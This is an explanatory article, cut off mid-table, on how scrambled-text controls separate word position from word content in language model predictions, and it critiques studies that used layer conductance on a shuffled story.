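# Scrambled Text as a Control: Separating the Effects of Word Position and Word Meaning in Language Model Predictions

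## What does it mean for influence to come from position or from content?

Researchers make a scrambled control by reordering or replacing the words of a natural text, which destroys some of its structure and keeps the rest. They run a language model on both texts and compare the results to separate two reasons why an earlier word can change the model's prediction of the next one, which are the earlier word's position in the text and the word itself. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the model processes text.

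### From context to prediction

Software first cuts a text into tokens, each a whole word or part of one. In the open models that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, a token covers four to five characters on average, and one of the models has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. A model predicts one token, called the target, from the tokens before it, called the context. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "once upon a", nearly all of the probability goes to "time". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers over a vast amount of text so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

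Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write it as a weighted sum:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

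Here $y_i$ is the output at position $i$, and the value vector $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the vector at position $j$. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over all $j$. The model computes each weight by comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at position $j$. A layer computes several of these sums in parallel, each called a head.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so during training the model cannot copy the answer from later in the text.

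Swapping two earlier tokens within a single layer doesn't change the sum, so designers add a positional encoding. With absolute encoding, the model has a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's own vector at the start, so the same word enters the first layer with different numbers at position 3 and position 8. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. When the model compares a query with a key, position affects the score only through the difference between their angles, which reflects the distance between the tokens. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), the central study on this subject, examines four models. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo use absolute encoding, and Phi-2 and Llama 3 use rotary encoding.

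### One word in three places

Take three contexts of ten words, each with the target "board":

- *Chess* no longer amused my brother, so he sold his …
- My brother grew tired of *chess*, so he sold his …
- My brother needed the money, so he sold his *chess* …

In all three, "chess" makes "board" more probable; without "chess", the word might have been "car". This is content-driven influence, the part of a token's effect on a prediction that depends on which token it is and how it relates to the other tokens. Now suppose the word in tenth place also affects the prediction, and would do so even if it were "garden" or "of". This is position-driven influence, the part of a token's effect that depends on its position, whatever the token is.

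The effect of "chess" is probably largest in the third context, where the word is also half of the phrase "chess board". The prediction alone is not enough to tell whether the larger effect comes from the word's late position or from its close tie to the target.

In theory, influence can come purely from position. If three tokens pass through attention layers in which each position gives equal weight to itself and every earlier position, then after one layer the first position holds only token 1, the second holds half each of tokens 1 and 2, and the third holds a third of each token. After the second layer averages these, the third position holds about 61 per cent of token 1, 28 per cent of token 2 and 11 per cent of token 3, whatever the tokens are. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified, attention-only transformer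 with a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows. Real models have other components, so the proof identifies a pressure towards early tokens but doesn't establish how strong it is in practice.

### Why natural text mixes the two

Some kinds of word are more common in certain positions. Yu, Cong and colleagues (2016), in *The distribution of information content in English sentences*, counted words by position in nearly two million sentences from the British National Corpus. The hundred most frequent words, mostly function words such as "the" and "of", were most common at the start of a sentence. They made up about 48 per cent of words throughout the middle, and rarer words became more common at the end. Position also matters in other languages. Across 186 languages, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language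 Learning*, found that a median of 95 per cent of function words stand at the edge of a phrase, against 58 per cent of content words, though the only content words they could use were adjectives and numerals. A researcher who measures influence at the first position of many separate sentences is therefore largely measuring the influence of words like "the".

Rahimi and colleagues have a decent remedy for this. They slide a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so each word they count appears once in each of the ten positions. The averages for the first and tenth positions then cover the same words.

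The sliding window does not help with the other problem, which seems more serious, that nearby words tend to carry more information about the target. Linguists call the tendency of statistically related words to be close together "information locality", and *Looking forward* (2025), a review of linguistic theory, cites corpus studies that support it. Scheibner and colleagues measured something similar without using a model. They computed the mutual information between characters, which is how much one character reduces uncertainty about another, and found that it falls steeply over the first five to ten characters of separation, roughly a word or two. A small amount remains over thousands of characters.

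Results are much the same over longer stretches of text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three open models only the last 32 tokens of a text, then lengthened the context until the model confidently produced the right next token. For 75 to 80 per cent of sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. The researchers counted only cases that the model got right with the full context, which may favour easy predictions. Because the shortest context was 32 tokens, their method cannot show differences within a ten-word window.

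A predictor could appear to prefer recent positions even if it had no information about word order. Such a predictor would receive the ten words unordered and weight each only by how much it revealed about the target. Averaged over thousands of natural passages, it would still give the most weight to the word from tenth place, because that word stood next to the target and was usually the most informative. Sliding the window would not change this, since the word in tenth place is always the target's neighbour.

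Natural text also shapes the model during training, because it contains many more short dependencies than long ones and so gives the model far more practice with the short ones, as McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*. To remove this imbalance, they built artificial languages in which the nearest one to eight preceding symbols carry no information about the next symbol. GPT-2 models trained on these languages came within 1 per cent of the lowest possible prediction error. The models took longer to learn them than matched languages with informative neighbours, and the delay generally grew with the number of uninformative symbols. The languages have only six symbols, but the results are strong evidence that a transformer doesn't have to rely on nearby text.

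A model might learn from ordinary text that the last few positions usually matter most, and then give those positions more weight whatever words they contain. That influence would count as position-driven here, even though the model learned it from the content of its training data, so influence can be position-driven without being built into the architecture.

### Primacy, recency and the lost middle

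Researchers borrow the terms primacy and recency from the psychology of memory. Primacy is extra influence of the earliest positions in the context, and recency is extra influence of the latest. The best-known demonstration, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), used whole documents. It gave models 2,655 questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 passages, and varied the position of the one passage that contained the answer. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when that passage came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in the worst case. When the answer was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, the model could score below the 56.1 per cent it achieved with no passages.

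In a second task, Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of a given one. They used random strings because features of language might confound the result, so the task is similar to the scrambled control. Several models again did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle of the input, while Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position. A U-shaped curve can evidently appear without any natural-language meaning, though not every model produces one.

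The effect has shrunk considerably since. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the document test with 20 passages and 500 questions per language, placing the answer at five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 gap amounts to about ten questions, too few to support a strong conclusion. Most models still showed a U shape, but the DeepSeek models gave more uniform results across positions when run in "thinking" mode, where they write out long reasoning before answering.

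A strength of these experiments is that they vary only the order of the passages and keep the content fixed. However, they measure success at a task. Rahimi and colleagues object that a drop in accuracy also reflects the difficulty of the task and the length of the context, so they chose plain next-word prediction with short contexts.

### Measuring influence

Comparing positions directly requires a measure of how much each token affects a prediction. Attention weights are the easiest to get, because the model already computes them. Gradient-based scores estimate how much the model's output would change if the numbers at one position changed slightly. Layer conductance, which Rahimi and colleagues use, is one such score. A more direct approach is to delete, blank or replace a token in the context and see how the prediction changes. But deleting a token shifts its neighbours, so an edit meant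 to test content can also change positions.

Attention weights alone don't answer the question, though for years many researchers treated them as if they did. In the formula above, each weight multiplies a value vector, and that vector may be tiny. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.07 to the sum, less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, where the markers separating passages received large weights but had short vectors.

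The attention sink is the worst case for anyone interested in position. It is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention whatever its content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often takes the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Taken alone, that weight exaggerates the primacy effect, because the first token's value vector is short. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the value vectors in five open models and found the first token's to be three to ten times shorter than a typical one. The first token still has some effect, since its vector tends to point slightly against the others, and Cunningham and Cirone argue that it actively damps the sum.

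Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. By the second layer, the vector at position 5 already includes information from positions 1 to 4, so a weight on position 5 no longer applies to the fifth token alone. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found across a range of language tasks that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based scores, and that very different sets of weights could yield the same prediction.

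Cunningham and Cirone tested this in four models of seven to eight billion parameters. They ranked tokens by four measures, including raw attention weight, then blanked the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. A good measure should pick out tokens whose removal harms the predictions, and raw attention weight did worst of the four. They excluded attention sinks because removing them does damage out of proportion to their meaning, so the result applies only to ordinary tokens.

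### What scrambling should do

Even an accurate measure of influence can't show whether the word before "board" had a large effect because of its position or its content, since the two are confounded in the text. Scrambling changes the text to separate them. For example, it could turn the third chess sentence into *sold his the so chess brother my money needed he*, with "board" kept as the target. The tenth word is now "he", which has no particular link to "board". Over many shuffles, each of the ten words appears last equally often, so if the tenth position still has extra influence on average, the likely source is the position itself.

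In its simplest form, the argument is that an effect that depends on meaning should vanish when the meaning is removed, whereas one that depends on position should remain. Rahimi and colleagues use this reasoning when they shuffle the words of a story, find that the importance of each position barely changes, and attribute the pattern to the model.

Both inferences need testing. An effect may vanish because the model behaves differently on text unlike anything in its training, even if the effect never depended on meaning. An effect may also stay because the shuffle left some of the content intact. For example, "chess" can still help the model predict "board" after being moved to fifth place. Or the measure itself may give late positions higher scores on any text, natural or scrambled.

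## How is text scrambled, and what does each method preserve?

What a surviving position effect means depends on how the researcher scrambled the text. The methods fall into two families. Reordering keeps the words and breaks the relations between them. Substitution keeps a frame, which may be the whole grammar or only the length, and changes the words. The example for both is a text of two sentences and fifteen words:

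> My younger brother needed the money. He sold his old chess board to a neighbour.

### Reordering the words

The bluntest method is to shuffle all the words, with every possible order equally likely:

> old My a sold money. the board younger He to neighbour. needed chess his brother

Capitals and punctuation move with their words here, as they do in the examples that *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives for most of the reorderings below. A reader can still guess the topic because all the words are there, but nearly all the adjacent pairs are lost. If a text has *n* different words, each of its *n* − 1 original pairs has a 1 in *n* chance of ending up adjacent and in the right order, so on average just under one pair survives, however long the text is. Real texts keep a few more because words like "of" and "the" recur.

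Rahimi and colleagues made their control by shuffling the full transcript of "Pie Man", a spoken story of 957 words, and then sliding their ten-word window over the result. Each window therefore contains words from all over the story. Two words that were neighbours in the original have about a 2 per cent chance of landing within ten words of each other. This disrupts the text far more than shuffling the words inside each window, which would always keep neighbours such as "chess" and "board" that close.

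A gentler option is to shuffle only within sentences:

> brother the My money. younger needed chess He a old to sold neighbour. his board

Few adjacent pairs survive this either, but "brother" stays close to "money", and "chess" to "sold".

To keep some pairs on purpose, a researcher can cut the text into blocks and shuffle the blocks. With blocks of two words, and then of three, the example might become:

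> the money. chess board My younger to a He sold neighbour. brother needed his old

> old chess board My younger brother to a neighbour. He sold his needed the money.

The first version keeps seven of the fourteen adjacent pairs and the second keeps ten. In a long text, blocks of *k* words keep roughly (*k* − 1)/*k* of the pairs. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, used blocks of one to seven words. They point out that large blocks change the absolute positions of about as many words as small blocks do, but leave more words beside their old neighbours. Varying the block size is therefore a good way to separate position from content. If the last position in the context had more influence with blocks of three than with single words, the increase would probably come from the tie between neighbouring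 words, because the position is the same in both cases.

O'Connor and Andreas also did the reverse, keeping the blocks of three words in order and shuffling the words inside each. No word then moves more than two places ("younger My brother the needed money …"), so the text keeps its general order but fewer of its exact word pairs.

Shuffling the order of the sentences changes the least:

> He sold his old chess board to a neighbour. My younger brother needed the money.

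Thirteen of the fourteen pairs are intact, but "He" now comes before the brother it refers to. In a long document, this method can move a sentence hundreds of words without changing its grammar, which is useful for studying distant context.

All of these methods move whole words. A researcher can also shuffle the tokens that the model reads. If the tokenizer splits "younger", "needed" and "neighbour" in two, the example might turn into this:

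> bour old need My . er money to ed chess the young . a He board neigh his sold brother

Shuffling tokens breaks up some words as well as changing their order. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) compared word and token shuffling by surprisal, which is higher the less probable a model finds the actual text. Token shuffling gave higher surprisal overall, and the increase was markedly larger for Balto-Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to consist of more tokens. A comparison between languages that uses token shuffling therefore partly reflects how finely the tokenizer splits each language's words. Rahimi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling whole words, as did O'Connor and Andreas, even though their models read tokens.

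### Replacing the words

"Jabberwocky" text, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, keeps the grammar of a passage and swaps out its content words. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether a short spell of training on an artificial grammar makes a model rely more on sentence structure and less on which words tend to occur together. For that they needed English with its structure intact and its word associations removed. Their procedure has five steps:

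1. **Tag the words.** The software library spaCy gives each word a fine-grained part-of-speech tag. "Needed" and "sold" are past-tense verbs, "younger" is a comparative adjective, "old" a plain one, and "brother", "money", "chess", "board" and "neighbour" are singular nouns.
2. **Pick out the content words.** These are the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. "My", "the", "He", "his", "to", "a" and the full stops stay where they are.
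3. **Fill the buckets.** All content words in a batch of text go into buckets, one bucket per fine-grained tag, and the program shuffles each bucket.
4. **Replace.** Each content word gives way to a different word from the bucket with the same tag.
5. **Restore the capitals.** If the original word began with a capital, so does its replacement. This preserves the visible start of a sentence such as "Chess bored him".

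The example might come out like this:

> My larger window painted the soup. He opened his wet moon answer to a lamp.

Fine-grained tags stop the program from putting a plural noun after "a" or a present-tense verb where a past-tense one belongs. They don't quite guarantee well-formed sentences, although Mita and colleagues say they do. "Sold" and "arrived" are both past-tense verbs, so the program could still write "He arrived his wet moon answer". Proper names also seem to be left unchanged, because spaCy tags them separately from ordinary nouns. An article about Kasparov would keep his name, which is a strong clue that the topic is chess.

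The size of the pool matters more than either of these flaws. Shuffling within buckets is a restricted kind of reordering, because a word can move only to a position that held a word of the same type. If the pool is a single article about chess, all the chess vocabulary stays in the text and only the combinations change. The topic disappears only when the pool mixes many unrelated documents, so anyone who reuses the method should check how many documents a batch contains.

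At the far end of this family, a researcher discards the text entirely and draws random tokens from the model's vocabulary:

> Tues ]; copper 1987 ually bridge http ober ing Lisbon +++ velvet

Mita and colleagues used uniformly sampled tokens as one of their baselines. Uniform sampling makes "the" no more likely than a fragment of computer code, so it does not preserve normal word frequencies. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a milder version in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. They replaced every word of a sentence with a random real word and kept the length.

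Researchers can also substitute whole sentences or passages. O'Connor and Andreas replaced a stretch of context with the text just before it in the same document, which is fluent and usually on the same theme. Kauf and colleagues replaced sentences with paraphrases, with other sentences from the same passage or topic, or with unrelated sentences. These versions are grammatical, so they can separate the effect of a text's topic from the effect of its specific meaning without scrambling the words.

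### What survives, and what a researcher can learn from it

The table gives the results for the example. Counts of adjacent pairs are out of fourteen, and those marked "about" are averages over many shuffles.

| Method | Word counts | Topic | Adjacent pairs | Part-of-speech sequence | Sentence length | Which word stands at which position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | kept | kept | about 1 | lost | lost | lost |
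| Shuffle within sentences | kept | kept | about 2 | lost | kept, but the full stops move | each word stays in its sentence |
| Shuffle blocks of two | kept | kept | at least 7 | kept inside blocks | lost | lost |
| Shuffle blocks of three | kept | kept | at least 10 | kept inside blocks | lost | lost |
| Shuffle sentence order | kept | kept | 13 | kept inside sentences | kept, in a new order | lost |
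| Shuffle subword tokens | kept for tokens only | partly kept | almost none | lost | lost | lost |
| Jabberwocky | kept for function words | lost if the pool is wide | 1 ("to a") | kept | kept | kept for function words |
| Random tokens | lost | lost | none | lost | lost | lost |

Shuffling all the words tests whether late positions keep their extra influence when the words in them are no longer closely tied to the target. It cannot show whether the result depends on vocabulary, because the natural and scrambled texts contain exactly the same words. The profile for the words of one story might differ from the profile for the words of a legal contract. Rahimi and colleagues address this by also measuring seven other natural texts.

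Jabberwocky text, by contrast, shows whether an effect depends on particular content words, but it doesn't separate position from grammar. In "to a lamp", the word "a" still makes a noun likely to follow, just as it did in "to a neighbour". If the position before the target keeps its influence in Jabberwocky text, grammar may be the reason.

The two controls are therefore more useful together. An effect that persists with Jabberwocky text but disappears under a full shuffle probably depends on grammar or word order. If it persists under the shuffle but disappears when the vocabulary changes, the choice of words must matter. If it persists under both, position is a much better explanation, though this doesn't rule out a bias in the measure. Random tokens remove vocabulary and grammar at once, but they are unlike anything in the model's training data.

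Reordering has a similar drawback. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) notes that shuffling its sentences removes both word order and well-formedness, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from either loss.

### Scrambled stories in the brain scanner

Neuroscientists scrambled films and stories before transformers existed. In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), people watched silent films forwards, backwards and in shuffled pieces. Early visual areas responded equally reliably to all three.

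Three years later, Lerner, Honey and colleagues did the same with speech in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*. Their story was "Pie Man", which Rahimi and colleagues would later scramble for language models. They cut a recording of about seven minutes into 608 words, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs and shuffled the pieces. They also played the recording backwards. Eleven people heard each version in a scanner. For every brain area, the researchers correlated each listener's signal with the average of the others. They reasoned that an area that needs coherent sentences would stop responding consistently across listeners once the sentences were broken.

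The areas formed a clear order. Early auditory cortex responded reliably to every version, even the backward one. Areas further along responded reliably only when words were intact, then only when sentences were, then only when paragraphs were, and part of the frontal cortex responded reliably only to the complete story. Finding this order required several versions, each of which kept structure up to a known length.

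In Lerner and colleagues' experiment, the strength of the brain signal, estimated from how much it fluctuated, was indistinguishable across all versions in every area examined. If they had measured only signal strength, they would have concluded that scrambling made no difference. Similarly, when a language model's positional importance profile stays the same under scrambling, some other measure of the same model might have changed.

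Second, "word-scrambled" meant something milder for the listeners. Lerner and colleagues sometimes kept two short words together when they could not separate them in the recording. The transcript in *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) has 957 words, but the audio was cut into 608 pieces, so many pieces must have contained more than one word. The listeners therefore heard many original word pairs that shuffling the transcript would break up.

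Such pairs can matter a great deal. Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, took twelve-word sentences and swapped randomly chosen words with a neighbour one, three, five or seven times. They measured how strongly nearby words belong together by pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_i, w_j) = \log \frac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}$$

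Two words have a positive association score when they occur together more often than chance would predict, as "chess" and "board" do. The researchers averaged the positive scores over all pairs within a four-word window. Even after seven swaps, this average was about as high as in normal sentences, and the brain's language areas responded as strongly as they did to normal sentences. In a second experiment, the researchers scrambled the sentences to separate related words, and the response fell to the level seen for a list of unconnected words. Both versions were ungrammatical, so the difference most likely came from whether related words were still close enough to combine.

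Kauf and colleagues used brain scans of ten people reading 627 ordinary sentences to fit a linear model that predicts the scans from the internal vectors of GPT2-xl, a large version of GPT-2. Then they gave GPT2-xl altered versions of the sentences and checked how well its vectors still predicted the responses to the originals. The alterations included local swaps, reversed order, scrambling that separates related words, and the deletion of different word classes. The meaning of the content words affected these predictions much more than word order or function words did. This held even when the researchers also fitted the linear model on altered sentences, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain it. But the study measured similarity to brain responses, and a model may well need word order to predict the next word.

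### What language model researchers took from it

The graded scale of scrambling is the method most directly borrowed from neuroscience. Alleman and colleagues, who describe their approach as an import from that field, found that shuffling small blocks distorted BERT's vectors from the early layers on, while shuffling large blocks did so mainly in the deeper layers. Lerner and colleagues had found a similar order in the brain, with later stages depending on longer stretches of language. Before comparing responses, Lerner and colleagues put those recorded for scrambled sentences and paragraphs back into story order, and Alleman and colleagues did the same with the vector for each word. This let them see whether the same word or sentence produced the same response in different surroundings, which an average over the whole text would hide.

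Others borrowed the contrast, in which a researcher subtracts one condition from another that differs in a single property. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, scrambled 20-word inputs to GPT-2 models and measured how much worse the models' vectors then predicted brain scans. They split this loss into three parts:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{word}} + \Delta_{\text{prediction}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

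The first part comes from information about individual words, the second from the model's ability to predict the next word, and the third from anything else, such as the meaning of phrases. Scrambling keeps every word, so they set the first part to zero. To cancel the second, they trained a copy of the model further on the story the participants had read, until scrambling hurt its next-word predictions about as much as it hurt the original's. Subtracting one model's loss of brain match from the other's should leave only a difference in the third part, and they found one in two language areas. The cancellation assumes a linear relation between prediction and brain match, which is only roughly right, since the correlation between the two in their data was 0.61.

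Subtracting the profile for scrambled text from the profile for natural text isolates the content-driven part only if scrambling leaves the position-driven part unchanged. Merlin and Toneva make a similar assumption in their subtraction, that scrambling leaves word information unchanged. The assumption is harder to accept for position, because a model might well give more weight to the last few words when the earlier ones make no sense.

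Rahimi and colleagues took the story from this tradition but used only the most severe level of scrambling, and only one shuffled version. By contrast, *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes a language-model rerun of the Lerner experiment that used 100 scrambled versions of a test story. One shuffle of 957 words still gives more than 900 windows, which is probably enough for a stable average, but it can't show how much the profile would vary from one shuffle to the next. Without intermediate levels, the results also can't show whether neighbouring pairs, sentences or longer passages account for any difference.

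## Do positional importance profiles survive scrambling?

Positional importance profiles survive scrambling, according to the measure Rahimi and colleagues chose. In each of four models, the profiles for eight natural texts and one shuffled story correlate above 0.99 when compared layer by layer. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that linguistic structure doesn't drive how a layer spreads importance over positions. But some of this agreement follows from the method and would appear with any text, and how much depends on what the scores measure.

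### How layer conductance works

Layer conductance compares two inputs, the real context and a baseline in which zeros replace every token's vector. For each input, the model computes a logit for every possible next token, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. The logit changes on the way from the baseline to the real context, and layer conductance divides this change among the positions in one layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced the method for networks that classify images and reviews. Rahimi and colleagues compute it for position $s$ in layer $\ell$ as:

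$$\text{conductance} = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the logit, and $h_i$ is one of the $D$ numbers in the vector at position $s$ after layer $\ell$. The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real context. The left-hand factor is the gradient, which is how much the logit would change if $h_i$ changed slightly. The right-hand factor is how fast $h_i$ changes as $\alpha$ increases. A number gets a high score only if it changes with $\alpha$ and affects the logit.

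Software replaces the integral with a sum. It fades the context in over several steps, 50 by default in Captum, the library that Rahimi and colleagues used, according to its *Layer Attribution* documentation. It multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the number since the previous step, then adds up the products. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that this gives the same result as the original definition, which traced the effect of every input number through the hidden one and took much longer to compute. In the paper's test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, ten steps worked about as well as a hundred.

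The steps are necessary because the gradient at the real context can be misleading. In an example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a hidden number is always twice the input, and the output equals the hidden number but can't go above 1. As the input rises from 0 to 1, the output reaches 1 halfway and stays there. The gradient at the end is zero, although the hidden number produced the whole output. Conductance adds up the gradients along the way and gives the hidden number the correct score of 1.

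The scores in each layer add up to the total change in the logit. A score is negative if its position lowers the logit. Rahimi and colleagues divide the scores in each context by their sum, so they add up to 1, and then combine the scores of tokens that belong to the same word.

Dividing the scores by their sum makes contexts comparable but discards the size of the effect. Raw scores of 1, 1 and 6 become 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75, and so do raw scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 1.5. If scrambling cut the influence of every position to a quarter, the profile would therefore stay the same. Dividing also produces very large shares when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, because the sum is then close to zero. The high correlations suggest that this seldom distorted the averages.

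There is decent evidence that conductance finds parts of a network that matter. For each of 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters (groups of hidden units) with the highest conductance in an image classifier and removed them one at a time. A filter's conductance correlated at 0.79 with the drop in the classifier's score. When they removed filters together, fewer than four on average were enough to change the classifier's answer. But neither they nor Shrikumar and colleagues tested a transformer, where attention keeps moving information between positions. This affects how to interpret the scores in deep layers.

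### Moving every word through every position

The first sentences of a text about chess are enough to show how the ten-word window moves:

| Context | Target | Position of "old" |
|---|---|---|
| My younger brother needed the money. He sold his old | chess | 10 |
| younger brother needed the money. He sold his old chess | board | 9 |
| brother needed the money. He sold his old chess board | to | 8 |

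The model processes each window as a separate input, so the word in position 1 has no context before it. In a long text, "old" goes on to occupy positions 7 down to 1. Words near the start and end of the text don't occupy every position, so Rahimi and colleagues discard them. In "Pie Man" this leaves about 940 words, each with ten scores per layer.

For one layer, these scores form a table with a row for each word and a column for each position. The positional importance profile is the average of each column:

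$$\text{profile}_p = \frac{C_{1,p} + C_{2,p} + \dots + C_{W,p}}{W}$$

Here $C_{w,p}$ is the score of word $w$ at position $p$, and $W$ is the number of words. Rahimi and colleagues reduce each profile to two numbers. The primacy fraction is the share of importance in the first 20 per cent of positions, which in a ten-word window means positions 1 and 2. The recency fraction is the share in the last 20 per cent, positions 9 and 10. If every position had the same importance in a layer, both fractions would be 0.2.

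The researchers ran this analysis on GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The eight natural texts are two spoken stories ("Pie Man" and "Shapes"), three Wikipedia articles (on Alabama, albedo and anarchism) and three texts from a collection of scientific papers. They range from 310 to 957 words and total about 5,900. The ninth text is the shuffled "Pie Man". The researchers also repeated the analysis with 50-word windows on "Pie Man", "Shapes" and the shuffled story.

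### Recency, primacy and word types

The recency fraction increases with depth in all four models. It starts at about 0.3 to 0.4 in the early layers, which is up to twice the equal share, and approaches 1 in the last layer.

Primacy is much weaker. It peaks in the early layers, where Llama-3 and GPT-Neo exceed 0.25, and then settles lower. Phi-2 has low primacy throughout, and GPT-Neo's primacy fluctuates between early layers. In an earlier version of the paper, Rahimi and colleagues reported that most layers give less than 0.15 to the early positions, which is below the equal share of 0.2. In such layers, they use "primacy" to mean a small rise at the start compared with the middle of the window. The fraction alone doesn't show this rise, because the first two positions would get 0.15 without any primacy if positions 9 and 10 took 0.4 and the other eight shared the remaining 0.6 equally.

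Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, found a stronger effect. They scored the input words directly, without dividing the scores by layer, and looked at the smallest set of words that accounted for 60 per cent of the total. These words clustered strongly at both the start and the end of the context. The pattern changed somewhat for particular models when they used other attribution methods, so recency is a safer finding than primacy, whose reported size probably depends a good deal on the measure.

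With 50-word windows, Rahimi and colleagues again found correlations above 0.99, a recency fraction that rises with depth, and weak primacy. The middle of the longer window received even less importance relative to the ends. They compare this to the "lost in the middle" effect, though that term describes models failing to find an answer rather than a dip in importance scores.

They also computed the two fractions at each layer separately for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and function words, such as "the" and "of". Function words had higher recency fractions in most layers, and content words had higher primacy fractions throughout. Both differences had the same direction in all four models and shrank to zero at the last layer.

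Each fraction is a share of a word type's own total, so a higher recency fraction for function words doesn't mean that they matter more than content words near the target. Suppose the scores of an average content word add up to 1.2 over the ten positions, with 0.66 of that in positions 9 and 10, and those of an average function word add up to 0.8, with 0.48 in those positions. The content word is more important near the target, but its recency fraction is 0.55, against 0.6 for the function word. These numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible, because the earlier version of the paper found that content words had higher average importance than function words in many early and middle layers.

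### Why recency must reach 1 in the last layer

A transformer computes the next-token logit from the last layer's vector at the last position. Changing that layer's vectors at the other nine positions would not change the logit, so their gradients and conductance are zero. The last position therefore gets all the importance at this layer in every text, natural or scrambled, even in an untrained model.

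The profiles of any two texts therefore correlate at exactly 1 in the last layer, and the recency fraction there is 1 by arithmetic. Rahimi and colleagues recognise this when they discuss word types, describing the disappearance of the differences at the last layer as expected. But they also present the concentration on the last word as the end of a growing recency bias. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025), an earlier brain-imaging study by two of the same researchers, also used conductance and reported that position dominates the scores in the last layer. The same arithmetic probably explains that result.

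The layers before the last are not fixed in this way, but the rise towards 1 is hard to interpret as a growing preference for recent words. In deep layers, conductance measures where the information is at that depth, which may be far from the word it came from. For example, in the context "Chess no longer amused my brother, so he sold his", the target is "board". By the last layer, attention has copied the information from "chess" at position 1 to "his" at position 10, and conductance assigns all the importance to position 10, even though the prediction would be different without "chess".

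Even in a model that used all ten words equally, the recency fraction would rise with depth. It would be near 0.2 in the first layers and 1 by the last layer, because the model must combine information from all the words at the last position before it can predict. Since this rise would occur in any model, the informative results are how early and how steadily it happens, and that recency is already above 0.2 in the early layers.

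Conductance could separate the two meanings of recency if it were broken down by input word. Dhamdhere and colleagues defined the score for each pair of a hidden unit and an input feature before summing over the inputs, and Captum also offers this breakdown. At the last position of a deep layer, it would show how much of the importance came from "chess" and how much from "his". If the share from the last two words stayed the same from layer to layer, the rise in recency would reflect information being gathered at the last position. Comparing the breakdown for natural and shuffled text would make the last layer as informative as any other.

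### What a correlation above 0.99 can hide

Below the last layer, agreement between texts is no longer guaranteed, but a high correlation is still easy to get when one position has most of the importance. These two profiles are invented:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | .06 | .04 | .03 | .03 | .03 | .04 | .05 | .07 | .10 | .55 |
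| Scrambled text | .02 | .03 | .04 | .05 | .06 | .06 | .05 | .04 | .10 | .55 |

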